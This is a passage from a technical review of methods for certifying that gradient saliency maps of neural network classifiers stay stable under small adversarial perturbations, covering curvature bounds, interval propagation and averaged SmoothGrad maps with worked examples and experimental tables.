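| Softplus with sharpness β | β/4 |
| tanh | 0.77 |
| ELU (t for positive inputs, eᵗ − 1 for negative ones) | 1 |
| Smoothed MaxMin with sharpness β | β/√2 |
| ReLU, MaxMin, absolute value | No finite limit |

ReLU has no finite M because its slope jumps at zero, and MaxMin has none because its gradient jumps at ties. The curvature certificate is therefore unavailable for most networks with the best certified label accuracy, including LipNeXt, which uses absolute values. ELU has no second derivative at zero, but it still qualifies because, as Entesari and colleagues point out, their rule requires only that the slope change at a limited rate.

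Smoothed MaxMin replaces the larger of two values with ln(exp(βx₁) + exp(βx₂)) / β, and the smaller with x₁ + x₂ minus that result. It is still 1-Lipschitz. When the two inputs are far apart relative to 1/β, it nearly preserves the gradient's length during backpropagation, much as ordinary MaxMin does. When the inputs are equal, it removes the part of the gradient that depends on the difference between the two outputs.

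Residual layers need more care because adding the Lipschitz constants of their two parts can overestimate the constant of the whole layer. For example, the function x − φ(x), with φ a softplus, is 1-Lipschitz because its slope is between 0 and 1, but adding the constants of its two parts gives 2. Entesari and colleagues avoid this by moving the average slope of φ, which is 1/2, into the linear part. Each part then has a constant of 1/2, so the sum is 1.

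### A ten-layer example

Suppose a network has ten softplus layers with β = 4 and weight matrices of spectral norm 1, followed by a linear output with a weight vector of length 1. Each softplus layer adds at most 1 to M, so M is at most 10. Suppose also that the gradient of the score has length 0.5 at a given image.

A perturbation of size 0.01 changes the gradient by at most 0.1, a fifth of its length, so the map turns by at most about 11.5 degrees. The map stays within 30 degrees of its original direction for perturbations up to size 0.025. Beyond 0.05, the bound guarantees nothing about the map's direction. If the map instead explains the margin between two classes, M must include the length of the difference between their weight vectors as a factor, which multiplies M by √2 when the vectors are perpendicular and have length 1.

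A perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 0.025 could change one pixel value by about 6 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, or every value in a 48 by 48 traffic-sign image by less than a tenth of a step. Changing every value by one full step would take a perturbation of size 0.33, more than six times the limit for any certificate of direction.

The gradient length of 0.5 is also optimistic. Each softplus layer multiplies the entries of the passing gradient by slopes between 0 and 1. A unit's slope is 1/2 when its input is zero, so if every unit in all ten layers had zero input, the gradient's length would be at most 0.001. To keep half of the length, each layer must retain about 93% on average, which corresponds to unit inputs of about 0.66 at β = 4. The Lipschitz bound does not guarantee this, so the engineer has to measure the gradient's length at each image and use that value in the formula. If the length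 were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the 30-degree radius would fall from 0.025 to 0.0025.

Lowering β does not solve the problem, because it also shrinks the gradient. With a gradient length of 0.5, certifying the 30-degree tolerance at 36/255, the usual test radius for labels, would require M to be at most 1.77 and therefore β to be at most about 0.7. At that β, the activation's slope is between 0.33 and 0.67 for inputs between −1 and 1. Ten such layers would reduce the gradient to less than 2% of its length and the certified radius to about 0.005.

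An activation with slopes close to 1 avoids this loss. For example, 0.9t + 0.1φ(t), again with β = 4, has slopes between 0.9 and 1 and adds at most 0.1 to M. With ten square orthogonal layers, M is at most 1 and the gradient's length is at least 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, at every image. The 30-degree tolerance then holds up to a radius of 0.17 without any measurement. But smoothness still conflicts with gradient preservation, though less severely. The gradient stays within 42 degrees of one fixed direction for every possible image, so the network is close to a linear classifier.

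### From the Hessian to anchored constants

Ghorbani and colleagues explained the fragility of gradient maps through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th entry of the gradient changes as input j rises. For a small perturbation δ, the change in the gradient is approximately the Hessian times δ, so an attacker who wants to change the map should perturb the image in the direction that the Hessian stretches most. If a score has second derivatives and M is the largest spectral norm of its Hessian over all images, then a perturbation δ of any size changes the gradient by at most M times the length of δ.

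In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues proposed limiting the Lipschitz constant of the gradient during training, by analogy with existing limits on L. Their formula multiplies, over all layers, the squared spectral norm of the weights by the Lipschitz constant of the activation's slope. This is not a valid bound, because a linear layer's slope is constant and so has Lipschitz constant 0. A single linear layer would therefore make the whole product 0, even for a sharply curved network. The error comes from assuming that the Lipschitz constant of a product of two functions is the product of their constants. The constant function 2 and the function x have Lipschitz constants 0 and 1, but their product, 2x, has constant 2, not 0. Ghorbani and colleagues call the calculation "suggestive rather than conclusive", and their advice to keep the spectral norms small is sound.

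Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, gave what they believe to be the first provable curvature bounds for deep networks. They showed that the Hessian of a score is a sum with one term per hidden layer,

Bᵀ diag(F · σ″) B.

Here B is the Jacobian from the image to the layer's inputs, σ″ contains the second derivatives of the activations, and F contains the derivatives of the score with respect to the layer's outputs. Each layer contributes one curvature term, which scales quadratically with the derivatives of the layers before it and linearly with those of the layers after it, as in the composition rule.

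Singla and Feizi bound the sum by multiplying spectral norms for B but absolute weights for F, so their bound on F can grow even when the layers are orthogonal. For example, if every entry of a 1,024 by 1,024 orthogonal matrix has absolute value 1/32, the absolute values in each row add up to 32. Each such layer can then multiply the bound on F by 32, although the layer does not stretch its input. The composition rule uses only spectral norms, so it avoids this growth. On a six-layer MNIST network, Entesari and colleagues certified larger label radii with their curvature bound than with Singla and Feizi's.

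In Singla and Feizi's experiments, the certified radius depended strongly on depth and training. They certified labels on MNIST with fully connected sigmoid networks, and compared the average radius with that of CROWN, a method that uses bounds on slopes. After ordinary training, the curvature method gave an average radius of 0.485 for two layers but only 0.0045 for four, where CROWN gave 0.195. When they added the curvature bound to the training loss as a penalty, the four-layer radius rose to 1.05, while accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 97.4%. These radii are for labels, but the explanation radius depends even more directly on M, so a deep network trained without the penalty is unlikely to have a useful one.

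Entesari and colleagues define an anchored constant, a less conservative alternative to M, by fixing one of the two points at the image x and letting only the other vary. This suits a saliency certificate, which compares every perturbed map with the map at one known image. At an input of 2, for example, tanh has an anchored Lipschitz constant of less than 0.582, although its global constant is 1. The slope of softplus is a rescaled tanh curve, so the same figure applies to a softplus unit with β = 4 and an input of 1. If every unit in the ten-layer example had an input of at least 1, each layer would add 0.582 instead of 1, and the 30-degree radius would rise from 0.025 to 0.043 for a gradient length of 0.5. However, a single unit with an input near zero can raise its layer's contribution to almost 1.

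The anchored version of the composition rule replaces one of the two factors L_g with the spectral norm of the Jacobian at x, which the engineer can compute, and the other with the anchored Lipschitz constant of g. Where softplus slopes have shrunk the gradient, these factors also shrink, so the tighter bound partly makes up for the shorter gradient. In tests on MNIST networks of different depths, anchoring considerably lowered the average bounds on both L and M.

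Restricting the perturbed image to a small neighbourhood of x can tighten the bounds further. Singla and Feizi tried this for curvature and raised the average label radius of an ordinary two-layer network from 0.50 to 0.58. A simple extension to deeper networks gave no significant improvement. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local (2025)* computes certified local bounds on L for deep feedforward networks by passing information about the region from layer to layer. It does not bound M, but its local bounds could replace the Lipschitz factors in the composition rule for networks whose layers are not 1-Lipschitz.

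*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) bounds the next derivative, that is, how fast the Hessian itself can change. Its composition rule covers smooth fully connected networks. If N is the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian H, the gradient changes by at most

‖H(x)‖₂ ε + Nε²/2,

which replaces the worst curvature over all images with the curvature at the image in question. For the ten-layer example, applying the chain rule once more gives an N of about 150. If the Hessian at the image had a spectral norm of 2, the 30-degree radius would then be 0.046, almost twice the value from M alone. The certificate would need a true upper bound on that norm, which power iteration does not give.

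### Training for low curvature

Entesari and colleagues added their bound on M as a penalty to the training loss of several CIFAR-10 classifiers. For one of these, a small 1-Lipschitz network of SLL layers, the penalty lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 57.2% to 53.2% but raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 46.6% at radius 36/255, and from 26.5% to 31.6% at 108/255. The network's certified accuracy at 36/255 is still well below BRONet's 70.6%. All these results are for predicted labels and don't measure the stability of gradient maps.

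In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) tried to stabilise gradients directly. They measured normalised curvature, which is the Hessian's spectral norm divided by the sum of the gradient's length and a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying a score by ten multiplies both its Hessian and its gradient by ten, so the ratio barely changes. The ratio also limits how fast the gradient map can change direction. If the Hessian's norm is at most C times the gradient's length everywhere on the line between two images a distance ε apart, the gradient's direction turns by at most Cε radians.

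Their networks use centred softplus, a modified softplus with a trainable β. Ordinary softplus equals ln(2)/β at zero, so its output becomes very large when β is small, and stacking layers makes this worse. Centred softplus subtracts ln(2)/β, so its output at zero is zero. For an input t, it approaches the linear function t/2 as β falls towards zero and ReLU as β grows. Training penalises the sum of the β values, so each layer becomes only as curved as the task requires. The networks also use spectral normalisation and a form of batch normalisation with a limited Lipschitz constant.

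Srinivas and colleagues prove that if normalised curvature never exceeds C, a perturbation of size ε changes the gradient by at most

Cε · exp(Cε)

times its original length. The exponential is there because the gradient may itself grow along the way, and a longer gradient permits a larger Hessian. They also give a simpler expression, ε times the normalised curvature at the original image, but this is an approximation and not a bound. When Cε = 1, the proven limit is 2.7 times the gradient's length, while the approximation gives 1 if the curvature at the image equals C.

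The proof needs a value for C, but the method for computing it is unsound. The theorem bounds normalised curvature by a sum over layers, in which each layer's curvature is multiplied by its width and by the Lipschitz constants of the layers before it. The width factor alone would make certificates for wide networks useless. The theorem also fails for some simple networks, such as φ(x) + φ(−x), where φ is a softplus with parameter β. At x = 0 the two slopes cancel, so the gradient is zero, but the second derivative is β/2. The normalised curvature therefore grows without limit as the small constant in its denominator shrinks, yet the theorem gives a fixed finite bound. The version for layers with a single input and output is sound, because no slopes can cancel. For ordinary networks, the sum can guide the training penalty but does not certify an explanation radius.

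The practical case for these networks therefore rests on measurements. The next table gives averages over test images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, for several versions of ResNet-18. The "low-curvature" versions were trained with the components and penalties described above.

| Training | Gradient length | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
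| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 69.5 | 77.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89.5 | 77.2% |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25.3 | 77.3% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 63.8 | 77.0% |

Combining both penalties reduced normalised curvature more than tenfold with almost no loss of accuracy. Training took about 3.5 times as long as standard training, compared with five times for adversarial training. The low-curvature method alone took only 1.6 times as long, but did little to stop attacks from changing the predicted label. Under attacks of ℓ2 size 0.1, its accuracy was 39.7%, compared with 37.6% for the standard network and 63.4% for the combination.

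Limiting only the convolutions' Lipschitz constants, using spectral normalisation, did not reduce curvature. Normalised curvature was 359, compared with 271 for the standard network. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the unconstrained batch normalisation layers compensated for the lost flexibility. Centred softplus alone lowered normalised curvature to 57, so most of the improvement seems possible without spectral normalisation, which takes more computation.

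If the average curvature of 25.3 were an upper bound, the gradient would turn by at most 30 degrees for perturbations up to size 0.021. For the standard network, with an average of 271, the same guarantee would hold only up to 0.002. These figures only indicate the scale, because the curvature at an individual test image can exceed the average. They also describe the gradient of the training loss, while a saliency map usually shows the gradient of a score.

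Srinivas and colleagues tested gradient stability by adding random noise with an ℓ2 norm between 0.001 and 0.1. Relative to its original length, the gradient changed about ten times less in the low-curvature networks than in the standard one. But random noise is a weak test of curvature, because a CIFAR image has 3,072 values and a random perturbation typically has only about 1/55 of its length along any given direction. If the score curves mainly along one direction, an attacker who perturbs the image in that direction could change the gradient map roughly 55 times as much as random noise of the same size.

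## Certifying gradient maps by interval propagation

The curvature constant M has to hold for every image, and a network of ReLU or MaxMin units has no finite M. Interval propagation avoids both problems by examining one image at a time. It starts with a box that contains every permitted perturbation of the image, then computes a second box guaranteed to contain every gradient map the network can produce for those perturbed images. If all the maps in the second box are acceptable, no attack within the first box can succeed. Wicker and colleagues introduced this certificate, building on their definition of a robust explanation, which sets a tolerance for each entry of the map.

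### From a box of images to a box of maps

In the box of images, each pixel value can rise or fall by up to ε. This covers all ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, and therefore all ℓ2 perturbations of that size as well. The forward pass carries the box through the network layer by layer. For a linear layer Wx + b, the program stores each interval as a centre μ and a radius r, and computes

new centre = Wμ + b,  new radius = |W| r,

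where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so the program simply applies it to the two ends of each interval. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), this kind of forward pass is at the core of all recent leading methods of certified training.

Wicker and colleagues add a backward pass that uses the input intervals the forward pass computed for each ReLU unit. If a unit's interval is entirely positive, its slope is 1, and if it is entirely negative, its slope is 0. If the interval contains zero, the unit may switch on or off within the box, so the program uses the interval [0, 1] as the slope. The program then works back from the output, multiplying by each layer's slopes and weights as in ordinary backpropagation. When both factors in a product are intervals, the program multiplies their endpoints in all four combinations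 and keeps the smallest and largest results. For example, [−1, 2] times [0.5, 1] gives [−1, 2]. The backward pass ends with a lower and an upper bound on every entry of the gradient at the input.

This backward pass starts from known weights if the map explains a score, but from an interval if it explains a loss, because the derivative of the loss depends on the network's outputs. In both cases, the whole computation takes about as much compute as four ordinary forward passes. The resulting box contains every reachable map, but it can be much larger than necessary.

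### An example with two neurons

Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLU units,

score = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the image (1.0, 0.9), both units are on. The gradient is 2 · (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (3, 1), so the first input is three times as important as the second.

With ε = 0.1, the input to the first unit has centre 1.9 and radius 0.2, so it stays between 1.7 and 2.1 and the unit's slope is always 1. The input to the second unit has centre 0.1 and radius 0.2, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.3 and can be negative or positive. If p is the slope of the second unit, the gradient is (2 + p, 2 − p). The program lets p range over [0, 1] and returns [2, 3] for the first entry and [1, 2] for the second.

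Both slopes do occur. The perturbed image (0.95, 0.98) switches the second unit off and gives the map (2, 2), in which the inputs are equally important. But the box also contains (3, 2) and (2, 1), which the network never produces, because the program treats the two entries as independent even though the same slope p determines both.

With ε = 0.04, the input to the second unit stays between 0.02 and 0.18. Every sign is determined, so the box shrinks to the single map (3, 1). This proves that perturbations of that size cannot change the map, even though a kink is nearby.

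### Testing the box against attacks

An untargeted attacker tries to change the map as much as possible. To bound this change, the program finds the map in the box that is farthest from the original by choosing the more distant end of each entry's interval. In the example with ε = 0.1, this map is (2, 2), at an ℓ2 distance of 1.41 from (3, 1). The map's ℓ2 change is at most the distance R to the farthest map, so R can replace Mε in the earlier conditions for angles and rankings.

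A targeted attacker wants to produce a particular map. The program finds the map in the box closest to this target by moving each entry as near to the target's value as its interval allows. If this map is farther from the target than the threshold τ, no attack can succeed. For the target (0, 3), the closest map in the example is again (2, 2). Its mean squared error is 2.5, so the certificate holds for any τ below 2.5.

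Wicker and colleagues also bound cosine similarity by dividing the smallest possible dot product by the smallest possible length of the perturbed map, but this bound can fail. Suppose the reference map is (1, 0), and the first entry of the perturbed map is exactly 1 while the second can be anything from 0 to 1. Their rule gives a minimum similarity of 1, implying that the direction cannot change, yet the map (1, 1) is 45 degrees away. When the smallest dot product is positive, a valid bound has to divide by the largest possible length instead. The earlier angle bound, with R in place of Mε, is also valid.

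The method can treat the weights as intervals too, and so certify the map against small changes to the model. For two intervals with centres a and b and radii r and s, Wicker and colleagues bound the product by

ab ± (|a|s + r|b| + rs).

This bound is valid but often loose. For example, the product of two numbers between 1 and 3 lies between 1 and 9, while the formula gives −1 to 9. The formula suits training because it avoids taking minima and maxima of individual products. An engineer can use the exact endpoints when computing the final certificate.

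### Training for narrow intervals

The boxes of ordinarily trained networks are usually too wide to certify anything useful. Wicker and colleagues therefore add the total width of the gradient intervals to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + α Σᵢ (upperᵢ − lowerᵢ).

The penalty is zero only if the gradient is constant throughout the box, which means the network is linear there. Training with a larger box therefore makes the network linear over larger regions. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, a large enough training box turned the curved decision boundary into a straight line.

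For tabular data, Wicker and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two layers of 256 units to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (the Adult dataset) or is a good credit risk (German Credit). An attack succeeded if it moved gender, the sensitive attribute, into the five most important features. Training with the interval penalty did not reduce accuracy on either dataset and was the only method that gave certificates. When the team altered training labels to introduce bias, networks trained with the penalty also gave gender more weight in their gradient maps than the other networks did.

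On MNIST, they tested a fully connected network with two hidden layers and a convolutional network with four layers. (The paper gives the width of the fully connected layers as both 128 and 256.) Accuracy fell by about 2% for each 0.01 increase in the training radius, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The targets were 20 pictures with a 5 by 5 bright patch near a corner, and τ was a mean squared error of 0.04. For the fully connected network, the certificates held even at ε = 1, so no image could produce a map within 0.04 of any target.

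These thresholds make the results weaker than they sound. If the error is computed from raw gradients, a map concentrated entirely in the right corner patch, but with values of 3 instead of 1, has an error of 0.128 and counts as a failed attack. For untargeted attacks, the threshold was 2.0 times the length of the original gradient. The text applies this threshold to the length of the most distant map, while a figure caption applies it to the width of the intervals. In either case, a value just below 2 allows an almost complete reversal of the map. Certifying that the map stays within 30 degrees would require a much narrower box.

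The medical experiments used 28 by 28 pixel images from MedMNIST. The team trained with radii of 0.01 for pixels and 1% for weights, then tested with 0.025 and 2.5%. Accuracy fell by 5% on DermaMNIST, which contains colour images of skin conditions, and by 3% on PneumoniaMNIST, which contains chest X-rays. On BloodMNIST, which contains images of blood cells, the share of images with a certified explanation rose from 0% to 73%, but accuracy fell by 20%. A pixel radius of 0.025 allows every value to change by about 6 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. For a colour image of this size, that is an ℓ2 perturbation of up to 1.21, far larger than the 36/255 usually used when certifying labels.

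None of the other training methods gave non-trivial certificates at these radii. The ordinary network for PneumoniaMNIST resisted most attacks, but interval propagation could not prove it safe. At smaller radii, 0.0125 on MNIST and 0.02 on PneumoniaMNIST, a penalty on the gradient's length also produced some certificates. Training for certified labels reduced the average interval width on PneumoniaMNIST from 10.2 to 0.026, and training on gradient intervals made the intervals about a hundred times narrower than that.

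Scale is the main limitation. Wicker and colleagues could not certify VGG-16 because the bounds become too loose in such a deep network, and their proof excludes pooling and batch normalisation. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness as a security measure, notes that interval methods in general need an additional training loss for tight bounds and until recently supported few architectures.

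### Larger networks and shortcut features

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, use the same gradient intervals to stop networks from relying on irrelevant features, such as the background behind a plant. A mask marks these features in the training images. Their method, Cert-R4, lets only the masked values vary, computes the gradient intervals and penalises the largest possible change in the gradient's masked entries.

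In one experiment, the training images were handwritten digits with a small patch in a corner whose shade indicated the label. In the test images, the shade was unrelated to the label. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was 22% with ordinary training and 95% with Cert-R4. The average width of the certified intervals for the masked entries fell from about 500 to 0.93.

The largest network trained in this way classifies microscope images of plants. It has seven layers and about 178 million weights, nearly all in one fully connected layer. Training reduced the average interval width from about 4,000 to 89. By comparison, every gradient entry of a 1-Lipschitz network lies between −1 and 1, which gives an interval of width 2 without any computation. Ghitu and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 and the language model BERT, but only with versions of the method that search for bad perturbations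 by sampling or by attack. These versions cannot provide certificates.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the interval backward pass to bound how much altered training data can affect a model. It doesn't certify saliency maps.

### Tighter bounds on the Jacobian

Much of the excess width arises because interval arithmetic ignores how values depend on each other. If x is between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2 for x − x, although the answer is always 0. Linear bound propagation reduces this excess by bounding each value with linear functions of earlier values.

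Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, apply this idea to the backward pass. Suppose a gradient entry J between −1.5 and 1.5 reaches an undecided ReLU. Interval arithmetic bounds the result only between −1.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues bound it between 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75, which halves the gap between the bounds and keeps them dependent on J. They prove that no other pair of straight lines is tighter. If time allows, they also use branch and bound, which splits an undecided unit into an "on" case and an "off" case and bounds each separately.

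Their experiments measure the local Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞, which for a single score is the largest sum of absolute gradient entries anywhere in the box. The next table gives upper bounds on this constant for small networks with 16 inputs and 32 units per layer, using ε = 0.1. RecurJac and LipBaB are earlier methods that rely on interval bounds.

| Method | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
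| Product of layer norms | 29.3 | 37.0 | 180.9 |
| LipBaB | 15.4 | 13.7 | 963.8 |
| RecurJac | 15.5 | 14.0 | 195.2 |
| Shi and colleagues | 16.0 | 13.2 | 35.6 |
| Shi and colleagues, with branch and bound | 15.4 | 12.4 | 30.3 |
| Exact value | 15.4 | 12.3 | not found in 1,000 seconds |

With eight layers, both interval-based methods gave looser bounds than the product of the layer norms, which ignores the image. Larger boxes had a similar effect. For a three-layer network, all the local methods gave a bound of 15.49 at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.2 RecurJac gave 65.3 and the product gave 33.0.

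The largest networks in these experiments were two convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, one with four layers and about 6.4 million weights and one with six layers and about 4.7 million. For the six-layer network, the new bound was about 350 times smaller than the product but still above one million. Shi and colleagues say that networks as deep as ResNet remain difficult, and that their bounds may be much looser in ℓ2.

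Although they report only the norm, their method also bounds every entry of the Jacobian, and they use these bounds to certify the entries' signs. On the Adult dataset, they proved for 98 of 100 test cases that the predicted probability of a high income never falls as working hours rise, over the full range of hours in the data. An engineer could also use the bounds in the tests of Wicker and colleagues.

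*A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) computes interval Jacobians for images under rotation, haze and contrast changes. Shi and colleagues point out that a single number can describe each of these perturbations, which makes the set far smaller than a box with thousands of dimensions. *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation* (Laurel and colleagues, 2022) replaces intervals with zonotopes, shapes that record which values share a source of uncertainty. For certified explanations, this made first derivatives up to 4.76 times more precise. *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Qian and colleagues, 2023) tightened local Lipschitz bounds on its largest convolutional network by a factor of up to 2,750 over an earlier zonotope method.

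### Intervals, curvature and 1-Lipschitz layers

Intervals do better than a curvature bound on the function 5 + max(x₁, x₂). At (1.01, 1.00), a box with ε below 0.005 does not reach the line where the inputs are equal, so an interval method can prove that the gradient stays at (1, 0). The curvature bound gives no certificate at any radius. For a smooth network with many layers, curvature may be the better choice, because in a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers, each layer only adds to the bound on M but can multiply the interval widths.

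Making the layers 1-Lipschitz does not prevent this growth. The earlier Cayley layer, a rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), turns two intervals of radius 1 into two of radius 1.4. After ten such layers, interval arithmetic gives a radius of 29, although the true values cannot move by more than 1.41. The radius can grow much faster in wide layers because interval arithmetic, like Singla and Feizi's bound, uses the absolute values of the weights instead of spectral norms. In LipNeXt, the channel-mixing matrices can cause this growth, but the pixel shifts cannot because they only move values around. LipNeXt's absolute-value activations have slopes of −1 and 1, so an undecided unit has a slope interval twice as wide as a ReLU's.

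A known Lipschitz constant could still help, because it gives a separate limit on the intervals. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, an ℓ2 perturbation of size r changes the input of any unit, at any depth, by at most r. A program can discard the part of each forward interval that lies outside this limit. With r = 0.1, for example, a ReLU whose input is 0.2 at the original image cannot switch off, even if ordinary interval arithmetic leaves the sign of that input undecided. The backward intervals can still widen from layer to layer, though the program can also restrict the interval for each gradient entry to between −1 and 1.

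It is unclear how much this would help in practice. Neither Wicker and colleagues nor Ghitu and colleagues report tests on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, and Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude 1-Lipschitz training from their work's scope. The closest evidence is the certificates that Wicker and colleagues obtained by penalising the gradient's length, but that penalty does not enforce a Lipschitz constant. It also shrinks the whole map, so narrower intervals may not mean that the map's direction is more stable.

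## Certifying averaged saliency maps

Interval bounds become too wide in deep networks, and networks with kinks, including the most accurate 1-Lipschitz ones, have no finite curvature constant. SmoothGrad avoids both problems by averaging gradient maps over Gaussian noise. A small perturbation can push a noisy copy of the input across a kink and completely change its gradient, but this happens to only a small share of the copies, so the average changes little. If the network has a known Lipschitz constant, this argument yields a stability certificate for the averaged map.

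### A bound from overlapping noise

Let f be a score with Lipschitz constant L, let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and let G(x) be the exact average of the gradient over all possible noise. A perturbation of ℓ2 size ε changes G by at most

√(2/π) Lε / σ, or about 0.80 Lε / σ.

In this form the bound is a derivation from standard facts, not a published theorem. The noisy copies of x form a cloud with density p, centred on x. The copies of the perturbed image x + δ form an identical cloud with density q, centred on x + δ. Both averages use the same gradients and differ only in how they weight them. Along any direction u of length 1, the average therefore changes by

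∫ u·∇f(y) (q(y) − p(y)) dy.

The gradient is never longer than L, so this is at most L ∫ |q − p|. Choosing u to point along the change in G gives the same bound on the length of the change.

The two clouds differ only along the line of δ, so the integral reduces to one dimension. There, two bell curves of width σ are a distance ε apart and cross halfway between their centres. Each has a share Φ(ε/2σ) of its area on its own side of the crossing, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Hence

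∫ |q − p| = 2 (2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1).

The standard normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π), so 2Φ(t) − 1 is at most 2t/√(2π). Setting t = ε/(2σ) gives the bound. The gradient is undefined at a kink, but a noisy input lands on one with probability zero.

The constant is the best possible given only L and σ, because the averaged gradient of the function L|x| changes by exactly L times the integral above when the kink lies halfway between the original and perturbed inputs.

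The closest published result is a lemma in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025), which gives a limit of Lε/σ, about 25% larger. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) states a smaller limit of Lε/(2σ), which cannot be right. For |x| with σ = 1, the averaged gradient rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.68 at x = 1, but their limit for this change is 0.5. Their proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds how much two distributions differ, and seems to be missing a factor of two.

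### Two worked examples

The gradient map of 5 + max(x₁, x₂) jumped from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01). With σ = 0.25, the averaged maps at these points are (0.511, 0.489) and (0.489, 0.511). The change falls from 1.41 to 0.032, within the bound of 0.045. The order of the two inputs still reverses, but the map now shows that they are almost equally important. Averaging also shortens the gradient from 1 to 0.71 because the gradients on the two sides of the kink partly cancel.

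For a general 1-Lipschitz score with σ = 0.25, a perturbation of size 0.05 changes the exact averaged map by at most 0.16. If the map has length 0.5, it turns by at most 18.6 degrees. For the curvature certificate, the averaged score has M = 3.19, regardless of the network's depth or number of kinks. The map stays within 30 degrees of its original direction up to a perturbation radius of 0.078, about three times the radius for the ten-layer softplus network with M = 10.

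More noise gives a smaller M, but the amount required is large. Certifying a 30-degree bound at the usual label radius of 36/255 requires σ = 0.45 if the averaged gradient still has length 0.5. The sample claim about the "no entry" sign requires M to be at most 0.7, so if the margin in that claim is 1-Lipschitz, σ must be at least 1.14, which is more than the entire range of pixel values.

### How sampling error enters the certificate

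A program cannot average over all possible noise, so it averages the gradients at n copies of the input, each with random noise added. Each gradient has length at most L, so the root-mean-square error of the averaged map is at most L/√n. For L = 1 and 1,000 copies, this bound is about 0.032. It does not depend on the number of pixels, because L limits the length of the whole gradient.

A certificate needs a limit that the error rarely exceeds. Replacing one noisy copy moves the average by at most 2L/n, and McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about such averages, then shows that with probability at least 1 − α the error is at most

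e = L (1 + √(2 ln(1/α))) / √n.

Agarwal and colleagues also bound the number of copies needed, but their formula contains an unspecified constant and so cannot produce a numerical certificate.

For α = 0.001 and 1,000 copies, e is 0.149, almost five times the root-mean-square limit. A user compares two displayed maps, each with its own sampling error, so the certified change is 0.16 + 2e. The next table gives the resulting limits for the example above when the displayed map of the original image has length 0.5. Each limit holds with probability at least 99.8%, because each map's error exceeds e with probability at most 0.1%.

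| Noisy copies per map | e | Largest change between displayed maps | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.149 | 0.46 | 66° |
| 10,000 | 0.047 | 0.25 | 31° |
| 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.19 | 22° |
| No sampling error | 0 | 0.16 | 18.6° |

With 50 copies, a common setting for SmoothGrad, e is 0.67 and the certificate says nothing about direction.

The program must also draw fresh noise after the attacker has chosen the perturbation. If it reuses the same noise, the displayed map is the gradient of an average of 1,000 shifted copies of the network, and that average still has kinks. An attacker who knows the noise could then search for a perturbation that pushes many of these copies across a kink at once. The probability statement doesn't cover this search because it holds only when the noise is independent of the image.

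### Which network the averaged map explains

The averaged map G(x) is the exact gradient of the smoothed score, which is the average of f over the same noise. If the vehicle runs f itself, the map explains a different function from the one that produced the label. *Model-Free Learning of Optimal Ergodic Policies in Wireless Systems* (2019) quotes the general bound on the difference between the two scores, which is σL√d for an input with d values. For a 48 by 48 color image of a traffic sign, with L = 1 and σ = 0.25, the bound is 20.8, far above the margins of 1-Lipschitz classifiers. Some scores nearly reach this bound. For example, a score equal to the distance from one particular image is 0 at that image, but its smoothed version is about 20.8 there.

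An engineer can remove the mismatch by deploying the smoothed network, so that the label comes from the averaged scores and the map from their gradient. The smoothed network has the same Lipschitz constant L, so the usual label radius applies to the margin between its averaged scores. Sampling error is smaller for these scores than for the map. Under Gaussian noise, a score with Lipschitz constant L has a standard deviation of at most Lσ for any image size, so averaging 1,000 copies leaves a root-mean-square error of at most 0.008 in the example. But the smoothed network has to classify images with a noise level of 64 steps out of 255, which requires training on noisy images and usually lowers accuracy.

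Agarwal and colleagues prove that if one adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, records the score each time and fits a linear function by least squares, the fitted weights converge to the averaged map G(x). They call this procedure C-LIME, a simplified version of LIME. It needs only the network's outputs, but the number of samples required for its guarantee grows slightly faster than the number of input values, while the number required for SmoothGrad grows logarithmically. In tests on three small tabular datasets, with networks of ten units per layer, the two methods gave nearly the same explanation after about 100 samples.

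### Stability against fidelity

If the original network remains in use, choosing the noise level involves a trade-off. Ye and Farnia measure fidelity error as the ℓ2 distance between the averaged map and the plain gradient map, and bound it by σ√d times a constant that depends on the weights. The bound can hold only for networks with smooth activations. For |x|, however small σ is, a point close enough to the right of zero has gradient 1 but an averaged gradient close to 0.

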